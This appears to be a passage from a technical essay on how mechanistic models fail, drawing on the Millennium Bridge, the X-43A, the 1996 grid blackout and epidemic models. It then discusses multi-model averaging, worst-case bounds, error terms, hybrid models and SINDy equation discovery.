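*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) uses two walkers to explain how the sideways force on the deck depends on the deck's motion. The walkers put their feet down at the same moment, one a left foot and the other a right. Each leg pushes the deck outwards like a sloping strut, and at first the two pushes cancel. If the deck then moves left, it carries both feet with it, so the left leg slopes more and pushes harder to the left, while the right leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. The net force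 then acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

On average, each walker therefore cancels a little of the deck's damping. With $N$ walkers, the total damping is

$$c_T = c_0 + N\bar\sigma,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average contribution of one walker and is usually negative. The damping reaches zero at $N = -c_0/\bar\sigma$, and with more people than that, any small sway grows. ScienceAlert gives the threshold for the Millennium Bridge as about 165 people.

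This formula shows why a test with a smaller crowd could be misleading. With 150 people on the bridge, the damping would still be positive, at about 9% of its normal value, so vibrations would die away and the bridge might seem safe. With 180 people, the vibrations would grow. Engineers who measured the damping would see it fall steadily as people were added and could predict the threshold. They would get much less warning if they measured only the size of the sway.

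Measurements from the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal fit this pattern. The highest sideways acceleration rose sixfold, from 0.2 metres per second squared with 73 people to 1.2 with 145. If the walkers' pushes were random and independent of the deck's motion, doubling the crowd should raise the typical response by a factor of about 1.4.

Belykh and colleagues argue that the Millennium Bridge's sway caused any falling into step among the walkers, whereas the popular explanation is that the walkers fell into step first and so pushed the deck in unison. They point out that crowds on Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge set off two sideways vibrations at once, and that neither matched the average walking frequency. The study they consider most definitive, at a bridge in Japan, found only about 20% of the crowd walking in time with the deck. Arup, the firm that repaired the Millennium Bridge,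 also found that, on average, each walker reduced the damping.

This evidence favours the damping explanation, although the size of the effect is hard to predict. It depends on the bridge's natural frequency and on how fast people walk, and for some combinations walkers take energy out of the bridge instead of adding it. A threshold measured on one bridge therefore can't simply be applied to another.

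The old equation produces growing vibrations if $c_0$ is negative, so a wider parameter range could have covered this failure. But no engineer would have included negative values, because the damping of an unoccupied bridge comes from friction and similar losses, which only remove energy. In the old equation, the missing effect appears as a negative $c_0$ whose value changes with the size of the crowd.

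Belykh and colleagues list earlier bridges that had shown the same behaviour: a German footbridge that responded strongly to 300 to 400 people in 1972, Auckland Harbour Bridge during a demonstration in 1975, and a footbridge at a Birmingham exhibition centre in 1990. Bridge designers had records of the effect but hadn't included it in their model.

Arup fixed the problem by adding dampers. The threshold is proportional to $c_0$, so carrying 2,000 people instead of 165 takes about 12 times the damping. The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* quotes John Macdonald, one of Belykh's co-authors, as saying that the bridge's form didn't cause the problem. According to their paper, however, the bridge's unusual flexibility and low mass did make it more susceptible.

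### The X-43A

NASA's X-43A was an unpiloted research aircraft built to test an engine at more than five times the speed of sound. A modified first stage of a Pegasus rocket was to carry it up to speed. On the first flight, on 2 June 2001, the rocket and aircraft began to roll from side to side about 11.5 seconds after a B-52 released them. The motion grew, and the rudder's motor stalled at 13 seconds. Half a second later one of the fins broke off, and controllers destroyed the vehicle.

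The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003) attributes the mishap to inaccurate models that overestimated the control system's margins. Much of the modelling came from the Pegasus rocket, and Pegasus flights had already exposed one weakness in it. In 1999 a Pegasus rolled and yawed unexpectedly as it passed the speed of sound, though it recovered and reached orbit. Engineers then improved the autopilot and the models of the fins and airflow, and later Pegasus flights succeeded.

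Pegasus had succeeded in higher, thinner air. To keep within the B-52's weight limits, the X-43A followed a lower path. Near the speed of sound, the pressure of the oncoming air was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. Pegasus's record was therefore good evidence that the models were accurate at its usual pressure, but much weaker evidence that they were accurate at twice that pressure.

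The investigators found several modelling errors, and none of them was enough to cause the accident:

- The mechanism that moved the fins flexed more than the model assumed.
- Someone had entered wind-tunnel data into the model incorrectly, and engineers had misread other results because they had too few measurements.
- The model left out changes that the heat shield made to the vehicle's outer shape.
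- Engineers had varied the model's parameters too little when they tested how the control system would cope with uncertainty.

Together, these errors made the models overestimate the gain margin for roll, which is the factor by which the vehicle's response to the autopilot's corrections could increase before the vehicle became unstable. Before the flight, the models gave a margin of 8 decibels, a factor of 2.5. The requirement was 6 decibels, a factor of 2. With the errors corrected, the margin was below 2 decibels, a factor of less than 1.3.

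The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board could reproduce the accident only by including all the corrections to the model and also varying the parameters within their uncertainties. Even the corrected model was stable with its parameters at their best estimates, so a verifier that checked only those values would have passed the vehicle.

The X-43A's original model, unlike Explorer 1's, could have shown the failure if engineers had tested a wide enough range of parameters. It would have become unstable with a response more than 2.5 times as strong as predicted, even if nobody knew about the heat shield. The 6-decibel requirement allowed for errors of this kind, but the allowance was too small.

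The diagnosis is weakened by its reliance on flight data and on models that investigators corrected after they knew the outcome. NASA didn't recover the wreckage, which sank in about 1,200 feet of water. Still, the investigators examined 613 possible faults and backed their conclusions with new wind-tunnel and mechanical tests. A second X-43A flew successfully in March 2004, after two years of further work.

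### The western North American blackout of August 1996

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, a heavily loaded power line in the American Northwest sagged close to a tree and shorted. About five minutes later, more lines failed and generators at the McNary power plant began to shut down because of faulty protection equipment. Power flows across the region started to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary generator shut down, the lines to California disconnected. The western grid broke into four parts, and 7.5 million customers lost power.

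In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same sequence of events with the grid's standard computer model, which combined data from the individual power companies. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltage did not fall as it had in the real outage, and the grid's frequency dropped only 60% as much as recorded.

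They had to change five parts of the model before it matched the recordings.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | What the real grid did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line to California | Two terminals with simple controls, which held the power constant | Some of its converters reached their limits as voltage fell, and its power began to swing |
| Automatic control of total generation | Left out | Raised output at three large power plants and put more strain on the lines |
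| Large steam turbines | Raised their output as soon as frequency fell | Could take minutes to respond |
| Power plants on the lower Columbia River | No representation of several controls and limits | Gave less support to the voltage |
| Customers' demand | Drew a constant current | Included many motors for air conditioning and irrigation |

A range of parameter values could have covered the turbine error, because setting the strength of the turbines' response to zero gives nearly the right behaviour. The standard model of the direct-current line had no equation for what happens when a converter reaches its limit, so no range of parameter values could have covered that error. Automatic generation control was missing altogether, as it usually was in simulations of this kind.

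The missing controls became important only after the disturbance had started. At first, the swings stayed the same size. After the power plants raised their output, each swing was about 18% larger than the last, and once the direct-current line also began contributing, each was about 62% larger. Someone who checked the standard model against small, everyday disturbances would have had little reason to suspect the direct-current line.

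With all five changes, the simulation reproduced the growing swings, although the final growth was about 49% per swing instead of 62%. The agreement is good but less convincing than a successful prediction, because Kosterev and colleagues chose the fifth change to improve the match. After the first four changes, the simulated swings still had more damping than the real ones, so the team altered the model of customers' demand. Other changes might have improved the match equally well.

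Kosterev (2013) wrote in a presentation that engineers can tune a model of demand to reproduce past events accurately, but that such a model can predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail". He also warned that grid measurements which combine the three phases of alternating current into one were no longer enough, because individual customers' equipment connects to separate phases and its behaviour had come to depend on exactly where in the voltage wave a disturbance occurs. A model corrected after one blackout can therefore go out of date as people buy new equipment.

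The model error was only one of several causes. PNNL, an American national laboratory, concluded that better technology might have prevented the breakup or at least reduced its impact. But planners whose model shows swings dying away have no reason to lower the amount of power they allow on the lines. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that after the blackout, the western grid's coordinating council required power plants to test their equipment's actual performance, update the results every five years, and use them to check the models. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, lists the 1996 blackouts and a western oscillation in August 2000 as examples of why such checks matter.

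### How often this happens

These four cases show that a model built by experts can fail because it leaves out some physics, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators write long reports about failures, not about satellites that behaved as expected. NASPI, a group that promotes advanced grid sensors, says that inaccurate models contributed to several North American power outages. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the disturbances that the models predicted correctly.

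Dalrymple and colleagues offer the best-known evidence in the other direction. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. If these figures are right and comparable, the rate fell more than 60-fold.

The two figures may not be comparable, because they come from different authors, McCullough (2001) and Cook (2014), who may not have counted the same kinds of bridge or failure. The first covers only new bridges, in which faults of design and construction tend to show up early. The second, as Dalrymple and colleagues state it, isn't limited to new bridges, so it may include many that had already survived for decades. Builders also gained stronger steel, regular inspections and a century of experience with bridge failures. Theory probably accounts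 for much of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

The Millennium Bridge wouldn't count as a failure in either figure, because it didn't collapse. Among the sideways-swaying bridges that Belykh and colleagues list, most recorded consequences were discomfort, closure or costly repairs. But in Cambodia in 2010, a crowded bridge began to sway, people panicked, and 456 died in the stampede. A low collapse rate is therefore weak evidence that bridges meet a specification that also forbids dangerous swaying.

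The history of bridges also suggests that engineers tend to address only the particular mechanism that caused a failure. After marching troops brought down Broughton Suspension Bridge in England in 1831, armies began telling soldiers to break step on bridges. That rule guards against vertical vibrations from people walking in unison, but not against sideways vibrations from people walking out of step, which designers were still neglecting in 2000.

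A large fall in collapses would still be hard to explain if the standard equations often left out effects strong enough to bring down a bridge. That is a good reason to trust the equations for ordinary bridges, which resemble thousands of earlier ones and carry similar loads, but a much weaker reason for something like the X-43A, whose designers relied on flights at half the air pressure.

None of these cases compares a mechanistic model with a learned one, so they don't show that a neural network would have done better. A network trained on Pegasus flights would also have lacked data from the X-43A's flight path, and before 1958 nobody had recordings of a thin, flexible satellite spinning freely in orbit. Records from other swaying bridges might have helped a network predict the sway of London's Millennium Bridge, but many of those records were anecdotes without measurements.

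The mechanistic models did make the errors easier to correct, although engineers corrected them only after the failures. Once engineers understood why Explorer 1 had tumbled, they could apply the same argument to satellites of other shapes. *Relaxation of Wobbling Asteroids and Comets* uses it to explain how those bodies settle into a steady spin. For the bridge, engineers could add the walkers' effect to the equation as a single term and calculate how much damping a crowd would require.

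## Rival model structures and error terms

An engineer who suspects that the equations leave something out can enlarge the uncertainty set in two ways. They can keep several sets of equations and prove the safety bound under each, or keep one set and add an error term, an unknown quantity of limited size that stands for whatever the equations omit. Either method makes the guarantee apply to more systems, but makes the bound weaker or harder to prove.

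### One growth rate, several epidemics

Suppose that an epidemic grows at a rate of 0.15 a day, doubling about every five days, and that people stay infectious for 5 days on average. Early in an SIR outbreak the growth rate is $\lambda = \beta - \gamma$, so

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma} = 1 + 0.15 \times 5 = 1.75.$$

With many diseases, though, people can't infect anyone for the first few days. The SEIR model adds a group $E$ of exposed people, who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious. If the latent period lasts $1/\sigma$ on average, then while nearly everyone is susceptible,

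$$E' = \beta I - \sigma E, \qquad I' = \sigma E - \gamma I.$$

When both groups grow at the rate $\lambda$, these equations become $(\lambda + \sigma)E = \beta I$ and $(\lambda + \gamma)I = \sigma E$. Multiplying them together and cancelling $EI$ gives

$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\right).$$

A latent period of 4 days raises $R_0$ from 1.75 under SIR to $1.6 \times 1.75 = 2.8$ under SEIR. The epidemic stops growing once a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population is immune, which is 43% under SIR and 64% under SEIR. If the town of 1,000 relied on the SIR figure and immunised half its residents, each case would still infect 1.4 others on average if SEIR is correct.

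Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, derives both results and a more general formula. Let $w(a)$ be the distribution of the generation time, the time $a$ between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If people mix uniformly, then

$$R_0 = \frac{1}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda a}\, w(a)\, da}.$$

Applying it to four structures with the same growth rate and the same average periods gives:

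| Structure | $R_0$ | Immune share needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIR, exponential infectious period | 1.75 | 43% |
| SIR, every infectious period exactly 5 days | 1.42 | 30% |
| SEIR, exponential periods | 2.80 | 64% |
| SEIR, periods of exactly 4 and 5 days | 2.59 | 61% |

More accurate counts of early cases can't distinguish these structures, because they all produce the same early growth. The whole epidemic curve may not distinguish them either. According to *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model*, SEIR curves with different latent and infectious periods have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in how far they are stretched in time. An SIR model with a 9-day infectious period roughly matches the SEIR example but gives an $R_0$ of 2.35 and an immune share of 57%, which is still too low.

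In *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005) fitted an SIR model and an SEIR model with less variable latent and infectious periods to an influenza outbreak among 763 people at an English boarding school. The fitted curves looked alike, but the estimated $R_0$ was 3.74 under SIR and 35.9 under SEIR. Preventing an outbreak would require 73% of people to be immune under the first estimate and 97% under the second. The higher estimate is hard to take literally. Wearing and colleagues attribute it partly to the small population, and they got 16.9 when they put the same fitted periods into a growth-rate formula.

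They also found that model structure affects the predicted benefit of isolating patients. An exponential distribution of infectious periods includes a few people who stay infectious for a very long time, so isolating them appears to prevent many infections. With more realistic distributions, the predicted benefit is smaller.

### Averaging over structures

Bayesian model averaging gives each structure $M_k$ a prior probability and updates it with the data $y$:

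$$P(M_k \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid M_k)\,P(M_k)}{\sum_j P(y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}.$$

The prediction is then the average of the models' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a neighbouring town has immunised half its residents, and the data give SIR a probability of 90% and SEIR 10%. One imported case can't start a large outbreak under SIR, but under SEIR it has a chance of $1 - 1/1.4$, or about 29%, of doing so. The weighted average is 2.9%, which meets a limit of 5%, but a guarantee that has to hold under every structure fails because 29% exceeds the limit.

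Statisticians distinguish a closed case, where the true model is on the list but nobody knows which one it is, from an open case, where it isn't on the list and nobody can write it down. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) consider averaging appropriate for the closed case. They note that in the open case it ends up selecting the single model closest to the truth, as if that model were correct.

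Their example has eight candidate models, which are normal distributions with means 1 to 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and, as they accumulate, the weight on the model with mean 3 approaches 100%. Suppose that values above 6 are unsafe and that the agreed limit on their probability is 0.2%. Under the model with mean 3, the risk is 0.13%, which is within the limit, but the true risk is 0.47%.

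The weights can also strongly favour one model without good reason. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers candidates that give an event a probability of 0.2 or 0.8 when the true probability is near 0.5. If it is exactly 0.5, as with a fair coin, the two candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which by chance alone puts the odds at about a million to one in favour of one candidate. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in published work in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

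*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician Edward George's view that averaging models predicts better than selecting one, even when every candidate is wrong. Yao and colleagues found the same advantage in regression simulations, but it disappeared as the data grew and the average converged to a single model.

They recommend stacking instead, which weights the models so that their combination best predicts each data point from the others. In the example with eight candidates, stacking would eventually put about 60% of the weight on mean 3 and 40% on mean 4. The estimated risk of exceeding 6 would then be about 1%, which is cautious because it is twice the true risk. Stacking doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate, because it aims for the best average accuracy, which a rare dangerous outcome hardly affects.

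### Requiring the bound under every structure

A worst-case guarantee uses the highest risk that any structure on the list gives. Suppose a modeller computes a 95% confidence region for the parameters of each of ten structures, then proves the bound for every model in all ten regions. If one of the structures is true, only its region has to contain the true parameters, so the overall confidence is still 95% and the modeller doesn't have to divide the permitted 5% error among the ten structures. However, the modeller needs ten proofs instead of one, and the bound is only as strong as the worst structure allows. In the epidemic, the town has to immunise 640 people instead of 430.

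Sometimes a single calculation covers infinitely many structures. If contact tracing shows that the generation time averages 9 days, as in the SEIR example with exponential periods, Ma's formula implies that $R_0$ is at most $e^{0.15 \times 9} \approx 3.86$, whatever the distribution around that average. This is because the integral in the formula is smallest when every generation takes exactly 9 days. An immune share of 74% is then enough for every structure with uniform mixing, compared with 64% for the SEIR model alone. The higher share requires 100 more vaccinations but no knowledge of the exact distribution.

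Yao and colleagues would ideally replace a list of candidate models with one larger model that contains each of them as a special case. SIR, for example, is SEIR with a latent period of zero. If the modeller allows any latent period from 0 to 4 days, the choice between structures becomes uncertainty about one parameter, and contact tracing can reduce that uncertainty.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combines worst-case estimates with Bayesian updating. Suppose one of several theories is correct. If that theory has little weight, averaging the theories' risk estimates can hide a real danger, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the true risk. To keep absurd theories from determining the estimate, the method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined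 probability of itself and those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is never dropped, however much data arrives.

They tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which "explodes" if a reward is too large. An agent had to learn which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied. With $\alpha$ near 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the safeguard performed much like one that used the averaged risk, which avoided all explosions when the permitted risk was low. To satisfy the theorem with $\delta = 0.05$ and equal priors, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005, so the proven guarantee applies only to very cautious settings.

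This was a closed case, because the true rule was always among the 1,024. In the open case, dropping theories can remove the protection. With Yao and colleagues' eight candidates, equal priors and $\alpha = 0.006$, the safeguard at first keeps the model with mean 4, which puts the risk of exceeding 6 at 2.3%, above the true 0.47%. After about 50 observations, that model is typically improbable enough to be dropped. Only the model with mean 3 remains, and it puts the risk at 0.13%, which is too low, so the guarantee no longer holds.

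In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing hypotheses the serious danger, since a wrong extra hypothesis only makes the system more cautious. He suggests that an AI system should at least consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans also miss. Considering those theories might have helped with Explorer 1, because astronomers already understood the effect of energy loss, but it wouldn't have revealed that someone had entered the X-43A's wind-tunnel data incorrectly.

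Having a program propose the structures does not guarantee a complete list either. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) says there is no reason to expect the true model to be among candidates written by a language model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats scientific discovery in general as a setting where the true model cannot be assumed to be among the candidates, and recommends checking whether even the best candidate fits the data well enough in absolute terms.

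### Whether the models fail together

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is a large test of using several model structures. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections, each combining projections from four to nine teams. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked how often the outcome fell inside the 95% intervals, using only the weeks and scenarios whose assumptions had stayed close to reality.

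| Weekly outcome | Combined projection | Median single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospitalisations | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

Combining the models roughly doubled the coverage, but about 20% of outcomes still fell outside the 95% interval. The hub also left out the highest and lowest values when it combined the projections. This improved the overall score, but a worst-case guarantee needs those values.

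The failures of the scenario assumptions are more worrying. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a new variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. Every team worked from the same scenarios, so this invalidated all the models in a round at once, and using nine teams instead of one gave little extra protection against errors about variants.

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 groups to project the effects of four reopening policies on an American county of 100,000 people. The 17 resulting models mostly ranked the policies in the same order, but their projected numbers of infections were very different. A single model's projections typically had less than half the uncertainty of the combined result. For a county with 200 hospital beds, the combined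 chance of running out of beds was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened two weeks after the peak. These figures are enough to choose between the two policies, but they don't bound the risk of either, because each is an average over the models, and some models must have given a chance at least that high.

Climate research has studied shared errors for longer. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) argue that the spread among a major set of climate models probably understates the real uncertainty, because modelling groups had shared methods for years and their models had defects in common. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) adds that some research centres share components or code them in similar ways.

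A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of $K$ models has an error with variance $v$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If nine models have independent errors, each with variance $v$, the error of their average has variance $0.11v$. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance is $0.56v$, slightly worse than the $0.5v$ for two independent models. The spread between the models doesn't reveal a shared error, because it moves them all in the same direction. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) therefore estimates the dependence between models from observations as well as model outputs. This can correct for errors the models have shared in the past climate, but not for errors in a process that matters only in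 a warmer climate, because the observations contain no evidence of it.

Duplicated models distort averages too. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the candidate with mean 4, model averaging gave that candidate more and more weight. Stacking was unaffected apart from numerical fluctuations. A worst-case bound wouldn't change either, since copying a model doesn't alter the highest risk among the candidates.

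### Adding an error term to the equations

An error term covers structures that nobody has written down. Suppose the model says $z' = f(z)$, while the real system follows

$$x' = f(x) + e(t), \qquad |e(t)| \le \delta.$$

The error $e(t)$ can be anything within the limit, so this is a form of Knightian uncertainty. Suppose also that $f$ never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two states. Then $L$ limits how fast nearby trajectories can separate. If the model and the system start together, the gap $g = |x - z|$ between them satisfies

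$$g' \le Lg + \delta, \qquad g(0) = 0.$$

Multiplying by $e^{-Lt}$ turns this into $(g e^{-Lt})' \le \delta e^{-Lt}$. Integrating from 0 to $t$ and multiplying back gives

$$g(t) \le \frac{\delta}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

For $\delta = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $t = 5$, the bound is about 1.5. Without the exponential growth, the same error would add up to only 0.05.

Suppose visitors could add as many as one infectious person a day to the epidemic growing at 0.15 a day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, $L$ is 0.15, so the model could be wrong by about 48 people after two weeks and 149 after three. An error of 149 would exceed the margin of 97 between a typical peak of 153 and the limit of 250.

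The formula can be far too pessimistic for systems in which trajectories converge. If $x' = -x + e(t)$, then $L$ is still 1, but the $-x$ term shrinks the gap as errors add to it, so the gap never exceeds $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the general formula allows a gap of 1.5 after five time units. A verifier can avoid this by replacing $L$ with a rate that is negative when trajectories approach each other.

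An error term would have exposed the weakness of the proof for Explorer 1. In the rigid-body equations, the tilt of the axis is constant. If a verifier allows the tilt to drift by up to $\delta$ degrees a minute, the tilt can change by up to $60\delta$ degrees in an hour, so the verifier cannot guarantee for any positive $\delta$ that the axis will hold its direction indefinitely. Engineers would have had to explain why the drift was exactly zero or accept a guarantee with a time limit.

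The size of $\delta$ determines whether the guarantee is still useful. In the earlier example of two isolated villages, SIR predicts 125 infections a week when the real number can be anything from 0 to about 250. To cover this range, the error term must allow for 125 infections a week in either direction. Keeping a second structure that counts infections in each village separately would give a much tighter bound if someone can measure those counts.

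### Estimating the error bound

Engineers can estimate $\delta$ by conformance checking, which compares recordings of the real system with the model's reachable sets:

1. Choose a trial value of $\delta$.
2. Start the model from the first measured state in each recording, and compute every state it could reach with errors up to $\delta$.
3. Check that each later measurement lies inside the reachable set for its moment, allowing for measurement noise.
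4. If any measurement lies outside, increase $\delta$ and repeat.

A loose reachable set can make this test too easy. Suppose the earlier system $x' = -x + e(t)$ has a constant error of 0.05, and we use the exponential formula to test a $\delta$ of 0.01. After two time units, the real gap is 0.043 and the formula's bound is 0.064, so the recording passes even though the true error is five times $\delta$. After half a time unit, the gap is 0.020 and the bound is only 0.006, so the recording fails, as it should. Restarting the model at short intervals therefore makes a better test.

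An engineer can set the limit at the largest $\delta$ that any recording requires. With 59 independent recordings, the engineer can then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future recordings will stay within that limit, provided they come from the same range of conditions. Reactor engineers run their code 59 times for the same reason.

In O'Hagan's simple machine example, the error grows outside that range. The best straight line for efforts between 0.1 and 4 is wrong by at most about 0.09 units of work there, so an engineer might set the error limit at 0.1. But the line is wrong by 0.4 at an effort of 6 and by nearly 5 at an effort of 20. The town whose clinics close is a harder case, because the SIR equations need no error term until 100 people are infectious. With 200 infectious and the clinics closed, they predict 200 recoveries a week when there are only 100.

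A recording can prove that $\delta$ is too small, but recordings can't prove that it is large enough for conditions they don't include. For those conditions, an engineer needs either an argument about the largest effect that the missing physics could have or a controller that keeps the system within the tested conditions. The controller works only if it can detect every condition that matters. The X-43A's team knew that the air pressure was outside the range of earlier flights, but a vehicle's sensors may not measure whatever makes the next flight different.

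### Equations with a learned correction

A constant $\delta$ treats the equations as equally unreliable everywhere. A hybrid model instead learns where they are wrong, by adding a flexible function to them:

$$x' = f(x;\theta) + h(x).$$

The correction $h$ can be a neural network or a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves that Kennedy and O'Hagan also used for their discrepancy function. A Gaussian process gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at each state. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere.

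Miller, Thorpe and Topcu (2024), in *Active Learning of Dynamics Using Prior Domain Knowledge in the Sampling Process*, start a Gaussian process from an imperfect physics model, then choose actions that lead to states where the data differ most from the current model or where the uncertainty is large. This addresses part of the problem with conformance checking, since the system searches for the model's errors instead of waiting to encounter them. The method can exclude unsafe actions, but only those already known to be unsafe. The proof that the model converges to the true dynamics assumes a finite number of states and actions, and that every episode visits at least one state-action pair whose uncertainty is at or above the average.

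The method's confidence band also depends on an assumed numerical limit on the unknown function's combined size and roughness. Far from the data, the standard deviation returns to the value chosen before any measurements, so the hybrid model becomes the original equations plus an error term whose size is set by the modeller's assumptions. A sudden effect, such as the clinics closing, can violate those assumptions without any sign in the data.

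Does a mechanistic model still need less data once it has a correction? Part of the answer follows from a simple calculation. Divide the states into small cells, and suppose that the correction is roughly constant within each one. Before any data, the modeller expects it to have a typical size $s$. With measurement noise of standard deviation $r$, learning the correction in one cell to within a standard deviation of $\tau$ takes about

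$$n = r^2\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2} - \frac{1}{s^2}\right)$$

measurements. Let $r = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$. Learning the whole dynamics from nothing, with $s = 1$, takes about 100 measurements per cell. If good equations leave a correction only a tenth as large, it still takes 75. At $s = 0.05$, it takes none, because the equations are already accurate enough. Good equations therefore save little data when the required accuracy is much finer than their typical error.

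The number of cells can matter far more. Dividing each of six state variables into ten intervals gives a million cells. If the missing effect is friction in one joint and depends only on that joint's speed, ten cells are enough. But this requires another mechanistic assumption, that nothing else affects the friction, and a guarantee that relies on it can fail if temperature or wear also matters.

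The experiments are consistent with this. El Asri and colleagues' system had to learn friction, but it still needed far fewer samples than one that learned everything. In Scampicchio and colleagues' 2025 unicycle simulations, the no-slip law also made learning faster. But the simulated wheel obeyed that law exactly, so the results don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the wheel slipped.

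Arriaga and colleagues claim that physical constraints provide the safety guarantees that robots need when they work alongside people. This is true only if the real robot obeys the constraints and the learned part of the model can't override them. For example, a neural network that corrects a pendulum's equations can add energy to the swing, which invalidates the proof that the pendulum never swings past its starting angle. An engineer can restore the proof by allowing only corrections that remove energy, but the model then can't represent the push that keeps a clock's pendulum swinging.

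## Finding compact equations from data

A correction learned by a neural network is hard to interpret and bound, so some researchers instead use a program to search for short equations that fit the data. If the search succeeds, the result looks like a mechanistic model, with a few terms that an expert can question one by one. But the evidence for those terms comes from the data and the limits placed on the search, rather than from a derivation based on how the system works.

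### Choosing a few terms from a long list

The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Kaiser and colleagues used in their control experiments. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, demonstrated it on the chaotic Lorenz system:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

The program doesn't know these equations. It has a recording of $x$, $y$ and $z$ at every thousandth of a time unit for 100 time units, and works as follows:

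1. Measure or estimate the rates of change $\dot x$, $\dot y$ and $\dot z$ at each moment.
2. Build a library of candidate terms, here every product of powers of $x$, $y$ and $z$ up to degree five. Including the constant, that makes $\binom{8}{3} = 56$ candidates.
3. Use least squares to fit each rate of change as a weighted sum of all 56.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold $\lambda$ to zero, refit the terms that remain, and repeat until the list stops changing.

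The three equations have 168 possible coefficients, of which the true system uses seven. Trying every combination of terms would take $2^{56}$ regressions per equation, about 70 quadrillion, whereas the published code repeats the fourth step only ten times. The code found the right terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values.

The threshold must be chosen carefully because a coefficient's size depends on the units. When an epidemic model uses shares of the population, the infection term is $2si$ and the recovery term is $i$. In counts for the town of 1,000, the infection term becomes $0.002\,SI$, and a threshold of 0.1 would delete it but keep the recovery term. Brunton and colleagues suggest testing different thresholds on data held back from the fit and choosing the point where adding terms no longer improves accuracy much.

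### When it finds the wrong terms

The library is an assumption about the form of the equations, although Brunton and colleagues describe their method as making none. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states more carefully that the method requires measurements of the right state variables and a library rich enough to express the dynamics.

A polynomial library can't express the pendulum's $\sin\varphi$ exactly. For swings of up to 30 degrees, $\varphi - \varphi^3/6$ is accurate to about 0.0003, so the fit would look excellent. At 180 degrees, the same formula gives about −2.0 instead of zero. The library also can't represent the clinics that close at 100 infectious people, because the recovery rate drops suddenly there. SINDy may compensate for a missing variable by changing the coefficients of the available terms, as it did when Kaiser and colleagues hid two types of immune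 cell.

Noise causes most of its error in the first step, when rates of change are estimated. If each measurement of $x$ has an error of 0.01, a rate of change computed from two measurements 0.002 time units apart has an error of about $0.01\sqrt{2}/0.002 \approx 7$. Sampling more often makes this worse. In the Lorenz test, Brunton and colleagues added noise directly to the rates of change, which avoids the problem, although they also describe ways to smooth noisy derivatives. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) discusses a version that compares the change in $x$ over a longer interval with the integral of the candidate terms over that interval. The error in the measured change then stays at about 0.014 regardless of the sampling rate.

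Brunton and colleagues found that, as noise increased in the Lorenz example, SINDy selected the wrong terms before its coefficients became very inaccurate. An engineer who checks only the uncertainty in the coefficients could therefore miss the more serious error.

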